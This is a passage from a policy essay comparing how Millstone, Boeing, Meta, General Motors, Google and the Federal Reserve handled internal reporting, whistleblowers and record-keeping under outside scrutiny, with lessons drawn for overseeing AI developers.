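Internal reports at Millstone more than doubled, and the share found to be justified stayed at 55 per cent. That share should have fallen if employees had just become more willing to report trivial problems. The company itself judged which reports were justified, but NRC reviewers read 18 of its case files and found that the evidence supported its conclusions. Reports to the NRC did not fall at first, and in 1997 Millstone had more of them than any other American nuclear site. They dropped substantially only in the second half of 1998.

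The NRC also warned that the company's count of troubled departments might no longer be a useful indicator. The count had fallen from 33 to nine, but the company had also stopped listing departments whose problems it caught early.

The commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart in June 1998, more than two years after it shut. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999), the NRC's staff recommended ending the oversight, although they still saw "some fragility" in the new arrangements. One commissioner, voting in favour, also endorsed the company's plan to keep Little Harbor as a consultant (NRC, 1999).

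That plan required a change to Little Harbor's contract, which had banned it from working for the company for a year after the order ended. The ban was meant to stop it from writing favorable reports in the hope of future business. The NRC's staff did not object to removing the ban, since Little Harbor had been suitably critical throughout. But the next overseer in such a case may expect the same exception and write more favorable reports as a result.

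It is harder to establish whether the change lasted. Millstone's later owner, Dominion Energy, told The Day (2021), a local newspaper, that the station still had an employee concerns programme and that staff could go directly to the NRC. This is the owner's description and is not backed by interviews like Little Harbor's.

### Boeing after January 2024

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had already set up an internal reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2019. In February 2024 outside experts gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the results of a study Congress had ordered in 2020. They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and said employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024).

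Some of these employees inspect and approve work on the FAA's behalf but are paid by Boeing. In April 2024 the engineers' union filed a complaint over Boeing's treatment of two of them, who had argued with supervisors for six months over the company's engineering practices. Boeing eventually re-evaluated the work. According to the union, it then gave both engineers identical negative performance reviews, which affect pay and layoffs. Fortune (2024) reports that the two had hesitated to use Speak Up because they feared their supervisors would not listen. Boeing said it had zero tolerance for retaliation.

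Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes changes to Speak Up, the company's confidential hotline, made after employees asked for more confidentiality. A report may no longer go to the direct manager of the person who made it, and employees can follow what happens to their reports on a private page. The hotline was already in its fifth year, so the lack of such a rule had evidently been a serious gap.

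Employees then reported far more, both to Boeing and to the FAA:

| Where employees reported | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Speak Up | January and February 2024, against the same months of 2023 | Up more than 500% |
| Speak Up | All of 2024, against 2023 | Up 220% |
| Speak Up | 2025, against 2023 | Nearly quadrupled |
| FAA | 5 January to end of May 2024, against all of 2023 | 126 tips, up from 11 |

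The first figure is from BNN Bloomberg (2024), the third from Boeing and the last from Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). The increase was steepest just after the accident. A 220 per cent rise means 3.2 times as many reports, so if the number had nearly quadrupled by 2025, it grew by no more than about a quarter that year. Boeing has published no totals in these accounts, and a fourfold increase would mean less if there were very few reports to begin with.

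The FAA received tips at roughly 28 times the previous year's monthly rate. Some of the increase must be due to publicity, because the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, had asked Boeing's chief executive to send every employee the agency's hotline details. Whitaker saw the increase as a possible sign of a better safety culture. Reports through Boeing's internal channel also rose, although companies had told the SEC that external reporting would draw reports away from internal channels.

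In one case the internal channel worked as intended. An employee on the 787 programme in South Carolina reported that workers might have skipped required inspections. Boeing immediately passed the report and its own findings to the FAA, and the programme's head publicly thanked the employee, as Fortune (2024) reported in May. The FAA opened an investigation, which also covered falsified records, and required Boeing to reinspect every 787 still in production. But Boeing was under intense scrutiny at the time, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

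An outside firm, working for Boeing under FAA oversight, surveyed the employees who act for the FAA. The share who felt that somebody had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024, so the decline began before the accident. The 2024 share still represented more than 50 people, and a third of those invited did not reply, perhaps including some of the most frightened. Boeing says that interference in 2025 was significantly lower than in 2022, but gives no percentage.

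The FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and its fuselage supplier between September 2023 and February 2024. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had judged that the plane didn't meet the standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an inquiry into Boeing, called such fines a cost of doing business. The quality violations happened before most of the reforms, so they are not evidence that the reforms failed.

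Two lawsuits from 2026 bear more directly on that. In one, a senior pilot alleges that Boeing's personnel department forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager it was about, and that the company fired him weeks later (Romero, 2026, *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*). If this is true, Boeing closed the gap in Speak Up but left the same gap open in its personnel department.

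The other suit concerns Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary that develops pilotless air taxis. Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*, describes a manager's allegation that Wisk cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline and fired the manager for reporting it internally. Both suits present one side of a dispute, and a company with more than 180,000 employees will face some such suits even if it treats most whistleblowers well. Boeing says it does not retaliate against employees who speak up.

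### What the regulator could withhold

Both companies had a hotline, a policy against retaliation and a regulator before their crises. At Millstone, the company began serious reform when it could not earn money from the reactors without it. After the NRC's earlier citations, the company could keep operating while it commissioned another study of its culture. After 1996, it lost electricity sales every month it delayed, and outsiders decided when it had done enough.

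The FAA also had leverage. After the accident it barred Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX, and Boeing says increases now depend on indicators agreed with the agency. But the six indicators Boeing describes measure how well production is running, such as how much work has to be redone. Millstone, by contrast, could restart only if employees were willing to speak up. A Boeing manager who wants to build more aircraft therefore has a strong reason to reduce rework, and a weaker one to make sure inspectors can object without fear.

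The FAA would find it hard to go as far as the NRC did. Millstone was one site, while stopping Boeing's production would hurt airlines and suppliers around the world. Managers know this, so the threat of a halt is less credible. The regulator must also be willing to act. The NRC had received complaints from Millstone for a decade. The US transport department's inspector general is now examining how the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

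Two cases cannot prove that the power to stop operations was the deciding factor, and Millstone also replaced key managers. Such a power could encourage secrecy, because a company loses more money from exposing a problem if a long shutdown follows. Little Harbor's free access to the site and interviews in every department made secrecy difficult at Millstone. A regulator that could halt an AI model's release would need similar access to the developer's staff. Its power would also have to cover use of the model inside the company, since a developer can keep working with a model it has not released.

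## Meta's internal research after the 2021 Haugen disclosures

In 2021, no regulator could halt Facebook's products or interview its staff the way Little Harbor had interviewed Millstone's. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The public learned from them that the company's own researchers had found that Instagram could damage teenage girls' mental health. The revelations led to years of congressional hearings on child safety (Silberling, 2025, *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*). Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

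No new whistleblower law took effect at the time, so the case shows how managers respond when a leak has just led them to expect more leaks. They would probably respond similarly to a strong protection law. The case differs from accounting fraud because a listed company has to keep accounts, while nobody required Meta to study its users' mental health. Its managers could therefore decide whether the evidence would exist.

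### Zuckerberg's question and the new rules

In September 2021, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop researching harm to users' mental health (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*). In an e-mail to two of them, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well for it. He said Meta reported more child abuse images than Apple did and got more criticism, because the reports made the problem look bigger on its platforms.

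This e-mail is rare written evidence of a manager's motives. It links the idea of doing less research directly to the leak, but it doesn't record a decision, and Meta kept doing research. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites internal presentations from August 2022 and June 2023. In the earlier one, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, so at least some staff were still investigating uncomfortable questions and recording the results a year after the leak.

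Researchers who later became whistleblowers say that six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta revised its policies on research into sensitive topics, including politics, children, gender, race and harassment.

Six current and former researchers gave Congress this account in May 2025, along with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. According to Whistleblower Aid (2025), the legal organisation that represents them, they also went to the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces children's privacy law. The *Washington Post* published their allegations that September. Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified to a Senate subcommittee, where Sattizahn accused Meta of choosing to "bury evidence of users’ negative experiences" (Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025)).

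A week after the hearing, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg about a "Social Issues Protocol" they had found in the documents. It required extra advance review of research on topics such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking. These topics are similar to those in the rule change of late 2021, but the senators did not say when Meta introduced the protocol, so it is unclear whether it was part of that change.

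### How lawyers allegedly controlled a study

Sattizahn worked at Meta for six years, latterly on virtual reality (VR), and left in 2024. The fullest account of the controls comes from Sattizahn, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to senators after the hearing. He says lawyers reviewed research on sensitive topics at every stage:

1. When researchers proposed a study, lawyers could refuse all of it, or one of its methods, because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge.
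2. If lawyers allowed the study, they could hold it up until the researchers had changed it to collect less incriminating data.
3. Once the data existed, lawyers ruled out analyses that might make a product look harmful. Sattizahn says Meta also erased data on child grooming and sexual harm because it was "too risky" to keep.
4. When researchers wrote up the results, lawyers told them how to word and frame the report.
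5. Lawyers then decided who inside the company could see it.

One of Sattizahn's studies found that experiences in VR had caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. He says a company lawyer then told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. He objected that this would make it harder to prevent the harm. By his account, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

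Other researchers described similar limits. According to the senators' letter, staff could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Whistleblower Aid says one researcher told a manager that they felt uneasy about avoiding evidence of harm to children, and was told to "swallow that ick".

According to Sattizahn, lawyers also told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves. He says they warned him that he might have to answer in public for what his research revealed. He took this as intimidation, though an honest lawyer might have given him the same warning, since several of Meta's researchers have had to give evidence in lawsuits.

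The lawyers' involvement could also make the controls hard to discover. Legal privilege keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of court evidence if they were made to obtain legal advice. A court can order a company to hand over a research report, but the messages in which a lawyer told the researcher to cut a section may stay secret. An outsider who reads the final version then cannot tell that an earlier draft was more worrying. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* reports the researchers' allegation that Meta's legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

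### Meta's replies

Meta disputes nearly all of this. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its VR platforms since 2022. That is about four a month up to the hearing, which would be hard to explain if Meta had given up on safety research.

Sattizahn doesn't dispute the number. He says that he and the other whistleblowers did many of these studies themselves, and that the count is irrelevant if lawyers had removed the questions about harm. The figure can't settle the argument, because it leaves out the studies that lawyers refused or altered and gives no comparison with the years before the leak. The records that the senators requested from Meta would be much better evidence than the total. They asked for every research application concerning minors under the Social Issues Protocol, with the reasons for any refusal or change.

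Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said Meta had never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13. The whistleblowers say they never alleged one. Meta could have allowed research on young children and still kept researchers away from the most damaging questions.

Lever also responded to the allegation that Meta had erased evidence of grooming and sexual harm. She said that privacy law requires a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn replied that the researchers had not interviewed the young child, had collected nothing that would identify the child, and had the mother's consent to discuss what had happened.

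If he is right about the facts, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) probably didn't require deletion, because it covers information that a company collects from a child. European data protection law is broader, and a recording of a mother talking about her child could identify the child even if nobody says a name. Even then, Meta could have deleted the recording and kept an anonymous note of what she reported.

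Privacy law restricts what Meta can find out about children. Because of COPPA, the judge in New Mexico, who was otherwise harsh on the company, declined to make it ask children for data to verify their ages. The judge also accepted that the law hinders Meta's attempts to train software to recognise users around the age of 13.

Finally, Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said that lawyers never edited results. Sattizahn calls this false and says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed every report he published after Haugen's disclosures and edited its results. There is evidence on this point from outside the group of six.

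### The lawyers' advice in court

The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in October 2023. Meta handed over documents for the case, then tried to take back four of them, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read the four in private and described them in D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

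In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because they were still developing. The lawyers were concerned that government investigators could use it. The third document was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta did not dispute the messages' accuracy.

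Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not withhold the documents. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which ends privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). That may be correct, because the data behind a slide can survive after the slide is cut. Meta's denial that lawyers edit results could also be literally true if lawyers gave the advice and researchers made the cuts, but an executive who read the shortened version still would not have seen what was removed.

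Williams found only probable cause, and expressly left open whether Meta had committed any misconduct. She refused to reconsider the ruling in January 2026 (Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July the District's appeal court let it stand because it contained no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta. That test is hard to meet, so the appeal judges may not have agreed with Williams's reasoning.

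Federal judges in California have ruled the other way. In January 2026, one held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June, a magistrate judge ruled that messages in which company lawyers urged an employee to alter a slide deck were privileged, but ordered Meta to produce additional versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). This compromise is sensible because anyone who compares the versions can see what changed without reading the legal advice.

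LCJ's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, from a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, makes a serious argument against the Washington ruling. It objects that Williams identified no actual crime or fraud and that companies depend on candid advice about legal risk. A lawyer who strikes out a researcher's unsupported remark that a product is illegal is doing ordinary legal work, but advice to remove a sound finding because an investigator might read it is harder to defend.

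### Did the leak cause the controls?

The strongest evidence that the Haugen disclosures changed Meta's internal research is the rule change of late 2021. COPPA dates from 1998 and the European data protection law had applied since 2018, so neither explains why Meta would tighten its rules that autumn. The large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health was under way by October 2022, about a year too late to explain the change. Zuckerberg's e-mail shows that he was thinking about doing less research around the time the rules changed.

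Sattizahn says the 2021 revelations "triggered" a systematic lockdown of research. He and Savage, who was at Meta from 2019 to 2023, worked there before and after the leak. Two of the other whistleblowers joined in 2022, so they can describe the controls but can't say from experience what research was like before.

Lawsuits explain Meta's later conduct better than the leak does. All four documents in the Washington case date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already being sued, and the lawyers said they worried about what investigators and opponents in court could use. A company facing such suits would get cautious legal advice even without a leak. But Haugen's documents probably contributed to the lawsuits, and if so, the leak also contributed indirectly to the later controls.

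COPPA gave Meta a separate reason to avoid learning that children used its products. The law applies when a company knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13, so a company that discovers such children among its users takes on duties it could otherwise claim not to have. In 2023 a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using its VR devices, "due to regulatory concerns". Lawyers for two of the whistleblowers quote this message in a letter that Senator Grassley (2026) attached to his own letter to Meta. Meta's lawyer could easily have given the same advice without Haugen's disclosures.

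Meta may also have suppressed research before 2021. Sattizahn describes the disclosure as evidence of a pattern over nearly a decade. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the project down because of that result, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

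Stone gave a different explanation, which LegalReader quotes. He said the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome a common problem, which is that people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may feel better because they expect to. He said the study ended because the researchers could not overcome it. This problem affects all studies of this kind, but the passages that the plaintiffs chose to quote are not enough to judge whether it was Meta's actual reason for ending the study.

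Most likely, Meta was already wary of damaging research, the leak led it to turn this wariness into formal rules, and lawsuits and COPPA then made its lawyers stricter. With only one company and no comparison group, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

### Safety measures since 2021

If exposure deterred Meta, its products should have become safer. Within weeks of the first *Journal* articles, Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13. Instagram has since made teenagers' accounts private by default. Meta also warns teenagers about suspicious contacts and possible sexual extortion, and blurs images it suspects contain nudity. It no longer offers end-to-end encryption on Instagram, which had made messages harder to check.

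The judge in New Mexico found that Meta had made "significant improvements" in protecting adolescents during the lawsuit, which the state filed in December 2023, more than two years after Haugen came forward. The threat of a court order therefore looks like a more direct cause than the leak. But internal evidence helped make that threat credible. The judge relied on Meta's research from 2019 to 2023 and on the testimony of Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director. Sattizahn also testified at the trial.

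Over the same period, Meta opened its VR products to younger users. In mid-2022 it decided to lower the minimum age for Horizon, its VR social app, from 18 to 13. Another plan, called Project Salsa internally, let children aged 10 to 12 use its headsets. Sattizahn says that outside experts advised Meta to study the effects on users first and that it went ahead regardless. Allowing ten-year-olds leaves fewer underage accounts to remove, and according to Sattizahn, an internal presentation described the lower age as an "alternative" way to respond to FTC pressure over those accounts.

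Meta points to parental controls and protective default settings for teenagers in VR. Parental controls work only if parents know about them, and Meta's researchers found that many did not. In one survey about Instagram, 2 per cent of parents had turned on parental controls. The default settings depend on users giving their true age, and according to an internal document, 57.5 per cent of teenagers on Meta's headsets lied about theirs.

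Meta thus became more careful on Instagram, where journalists, legislators and courts were watching, and less careful in VR, where few outsiders could see what was happening. The SEC's whistleblower programme seems to have led to a similar split between American and foreign companies. But most of the evidence about VR comes from the whistleblowers, and Meta may have been more careful on Instagram because it had more teenagers to protect there.

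Exposure has also cost Meta money. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in all. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and found that it had not adequately disclosed the risks to its users. Managers at other companies could take this as a reason to disclose their research findings. They could also conclude that Zuckerberg was right about Apple, because the court used Meta's own studies against it.

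But avoiding research would not have saved Meta in this case. Much of the evidence of harm came from state health surveys, which an expert witness used to estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem because of social media. Meta's experts disputed that social media was the cause, but the judge preferred the state's evidence. Outsiders would find it much harder to measure harm inside a VR headset or the capabilities of an unreleased AI model, so a company that does no research on them has a better chance of keeping everyone else uninformed too.

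### New whistleblowers and missing evidence

A lawyer who stops a researcher from asking a question has to tell them which question not to ask, and that makes the researcher a witness. Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge joined Meta in 2022, after the reported rule change. Their lawyers wrote that the suppression of research was itself one of the things that alarmed them. The shortcut example assumed that secrecy doesn't change how willing each person is to report, but Meta's controls seem to have increased that willingness among some of the people who still had the information.

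Researchers also found ways around the rules. When lawyers blocked direct research on harm to children in VR, some researchers read the reviews in Meta's app store instead. Horizon had the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and paedophilia. Others discussed the lawyers' advice with colleagues in writing, and four of those exchanges later came before Judge Williams.

Meta dismissed DeFriez and Sevedge in the first half of 2026. Their lawyers say each was the only person on his team to lose his job, and that Meta could have identified them from file-access records and hidden codes in documents. The company told DeFriez it was reorganising. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff in early 2025 that leaks made change less likely. He had a reason to say so whether or not it was true, because employees who believed him would have less reason to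 leak.

If a company hides a finding, the drafts, the data and the people who know about it remain, and a judge can order the company to produce the earlier versions. But if a lawyer refuses to allow the study, a whistleblower can testify only to the refusal, not to how many children were harmed. The staff who design the product don't learn about the harm either, so they can't fix it even if they want to. Some other companies have discouraged employees from writing things down, but their managers at least knew what they were leaving out of the record.

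Refusing to do a study is also harder to condemn. Companies seldom have a legal duty to study whether their products cause harm, and the six researchers went to the SEC and the FTC with allegations that Meta had misled shareholders and might have broken child safety rules. A company can also have good reasons to turn a study down. Questions about dieting can distress a teenager with an eating disorder, and a careful ethics reviewer might remove them. An investigator would need to know why the company refused the study to distinguish that reviewer from a lawyer worried about evidence, and the reason may be privileged if it is in a lawyer's message.

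## Records kept at General Motors, Google and the Federal Reserve

Staff have to write to each other to get their work done, so few companies can avoid creating evidence altogether, as Meta's lawyers allegedly tried to do with some research, but staff can be careful about what they write. At General Motors (GM), Google and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, people changed what they wrote or said because they expected outsiders to read it. The main threat was lawsuits at GM and Google and publication at the Federal Reserve, rather than whistleblowers.

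The cases still matter here because an employee can take to a regulator the same memo that a court can demand, so managers have the same reason to keep damaging facts out of it. But a whistleblower can also testify about what people said aloud, so moving a discussion from e-mail to a meeting room protects a company better against lawyers' requests for documents than against its own staff. The cases are therefore evidence about written records and open debate, but provide little evidence about compartmentalisation.

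### General Motors: meetings without notes

GM recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars in February 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch. The next month it asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, as he told senators in the *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). He set out his findings in the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014).

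GM's ignition switch turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the run position, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Cobalt stalling on GM's test track in 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. Engineers regarded such stalls as an inconvenience, because the driver could still steer and brake, and they overlooked the loss of power to the airbags. GM at first linked the defect to 13 deaths, but its compensation programme eventually accepted claims for 124.

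Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to a passage of his report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet. Valukas could not trace the instruction to any particular lawyer. Staff apparently passed the belief to each other, so a company can end up with poor records even if no manager has ordered anyone to stop taking notes.

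GM trained staff to avoid certain words. A 2008 presentation listed nearly 70 of them, including "rolling sarcophagus", "Kevorkianesque", "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". It suggested "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, published the list in May 2014 along with a settlement in which GM paid $35 million for reporting the ignition switch defect late.

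GM had reason to worry about what its engineers wrote. Jennings (2016), in a law journal article on GM, lists the Corvair and the Malibu among the company's earlier problem cars. The 2008 list included the phrase "Corvair-like". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later reduced, to six people burned in a Malibu. Their lawyers had used a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer calculated what deaths in fuel fires cost the company per car.

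Some of the advice was reasonable. An engineer who calls a car a death trap before anyone has investigated it may be wrong, and the phrase will sound terrible in court. But GM also used the word "safety" to classify faults. Engineers were supposed to fix a safety problem whatever the cost, while the cost of fixing a mere inconvenience had to be justified. Teaching staff to avoid the word therefore discouraged them from using the label that would have got the switch repaired.

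### How GM lost track of the defect

Several committees considered a fix for the switch. One of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that somebody would notice if a fault in one part affected another. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not identify a decision-maker. Minutes might have helped him, though they wouldn't show who was responsible if the committees never chose anyone.

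The most damaging gap in the records was a missing part number. In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, authorised a stiffer version without giving it a new number. GM's investigators later noticed that airbags had failed in Cobalts up to the 2007 model year but not in newer ones. According to the records the switch had not changed, so it seemed a poor explanation. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and found the difference. Valukas thought GM would probably have had to recall the cars if others there had known about the redesign.

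DeGiorgio said he did not remember ordering the change, and there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits led him to keep the old number. The known effects of that fear are the missing notes and the avoided words, which probably made the delay worse without being its main cause. GM's files also contained a 2007 crash report in which a Wisconsin state trooper suggested that the switch might have disabled the airbags, but GM's investigators failed to use it.

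GM's lawyers also knew more than their superiors. According to Insurance Journal (2014), outside counsel warned them that a jury could impose punitive damages over the defect, but they did not act on the warning. They settled one victim's case for $5 million, yet GM's general counsel said he had not heard of the Cobalt lawsuits until January 2014. A record does not lead to repairs if only a few lawyers see it and they use it only to settle claims.

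Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but GM had hired him, and his law firm had worked for it before. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, from an American consumer group, objects that he ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to NHTSA for the recalled cars. It also points out that stalling alone had led to more than 300 safety recalls, so the engineers should have treated it as a safety defect even if they knew nothing about the airbags. Federal prosecutors later accused GM of concealing the defect from NHTSA between 2012 and 2014, and GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle the criminal case.

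GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, called the findings "brutally tough" and promised to act on all of Valukas's recommendations, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. The company appointed a head of global vehicle safety, hired more safety investigators and started a programme called Speak Up for Safety for employees to report hazards. An independent monitor watched the company for three years under its settlement with prosecutors.

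In 2014 GM recalled about 30 million vehicles, many for faults unrelated to the defective ignition switch. This suggests that many problems were known or discoverable but nobody had classified them as safety problems. The recalls don't show which reform mattered, because regulators, prosecutors and Congress were all examining the company that year.

### Google: chats that deleted themselves

Google's precautions were more systematic. In September 2008, while regulators were examining its planned advertising deal with Yahoo, two senior managers sent staff a memo telling them to think carefully before writing about sensitive subjects. They also announced that the company's internal chat tool would be "off the record" by default. They justified the advice by citing Google's legal and regulatory disputes, The New York Times reported in 2024.

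The Justice Department, which sued Google over its search business in 2020, described the company's chat settings in a court filing. Google generally kept messages for between 30 days and 18 months if an employee turned a conversation's history on, and permanently deleted them after 24 hours if history was off. Off was the default for many chats, including every conversation between two people, so employees had to turn history on to keep those messages for more than a day.

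In a course called Communicate with Care, Google also warned employees that their messages might come out in court. It advised them to include a lawyer in sensitive written discussions, mark the e-mail as privileged and ask the lawyer for advice. The Justice Department alleged that employees often added a lawyer who never replied, to disguise ordinary business messages as requests for legal advice. In other training, Google advised some staff to avoid phrases that might interest a competition regulator, such as "market share".

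Copying in a lawyer doesn't by itself make a message privileged. But a company that receives a demand for documents will usually start by withholding anything marked as privileged, and the other side must then challenge the claim of privilege without having read the messages.

### What three judges did about it

When a company expects a lawsuit, American law requires it to preserve relevant evidence. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its Android app store in August 2020. Google told the employees involved to keep relevant chats but left automatic deletion on, so each employee had to decide which chats were relevant and turn on chat history in time to save them.

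Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the law did not require perfection. It said the plaintiffs could not explain why the chats would contain anything missing from the huge number of contracts, e-mails and presentations it had handed over. The judge, James Donato, replied that there was little doubt the chats could have contained relevant evidence. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes both the defence and the reply.

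In March 2023 Donato ruled that Google had failed to preserve the chats and had intended to keep evidence from its opponents. He made Google pay their legal costs for the dispute. At the trial that autumn he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google (quoted in TheBlaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*). The jury found for Epic, though nobody knows whether it would have done so without that instruction.

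Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to explain the policy at trial. The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google's assertion that chats should have been treated* (2023) reports that Donato did not accept that chats were different from e-mail, because chief executive Sundar Pichai's testimony showed that staff used chats for business. By then Google had turned chat history on by default. A lawyer for Epic suggested it had done so because it "got caught". Walker said the company had discovered that employees were not following its directions.

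In a later order, Judge Donato also wrote that Google employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege to keep messages secret (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He found a widespread understanding at the company that people should discuss sensitive topics in ways that left nothing to preserve.

The judges in the two government cases also criticized Google but did not penalize it for the missing records. In August 2024 Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He wrote that he was taken aback by how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he declined to punish it because a penalty would not have changed his ruling. He added that the company might be less lucky next time. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology. She found that its disregard for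 the rules on evidence and misuse of privilege might well deserve a penalty, but saw no need for one because she had already found it liable.

A judge can reasonably decline to draw inferences from missing evidence when the remaining evidence is enough, but if every judge does this, a company that deletes evidence isn't punished for it when it loses and may win because of it. Google was penalized for the deletions in only one of its three cases, though it lost all three because contracts, payments and surviving e-mails were enough to prove what it had done. The surviving records may not be enough to prove that an AI company ignored a safety warning, because an executive can dismiss a researcher's concern in a chat that disappears the next day, whereas a default search agreement with Apple has to be in writing.

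Deleting chats lets staff joke and think aloud without creating a permanent file, and it leaves fewer old messages for hackers to find. These ordinary reasons are unconvincing as a full explanation because the 2008 memo referred to legal disputes and Google left the deletion on after Epic had sued. The three judges saw far more of the evidence than outsiders have, and none accepted the company's account.

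Missing records also seem to have harmed Google less than GM. Colleagues usually remember what they agreed in a chat the day before, but GM's defect took more than a decade to diagnose, long enough for engineers to change jobs and forget what they had authorised. Managers who keep fewer records may therefore notice no problem until they have to trace an old decision, such as why somebody removed a safety check several model versions ago.

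### The Federal Reserve discovers its own transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors, based in Washington, and the 12 presidents of regional reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any meeting.

From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed that staff then erased them. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reports that staff recorded over the tapes only after typing a nearly complete transcript, and that they kept a copy of the transcript. According to Notes on the Crises, a newsletter critical of the Fed, senior official Stephen Axilrod sought permission to destroy the transcripts, but nobody was willing to do it, so he left them in a drawer.

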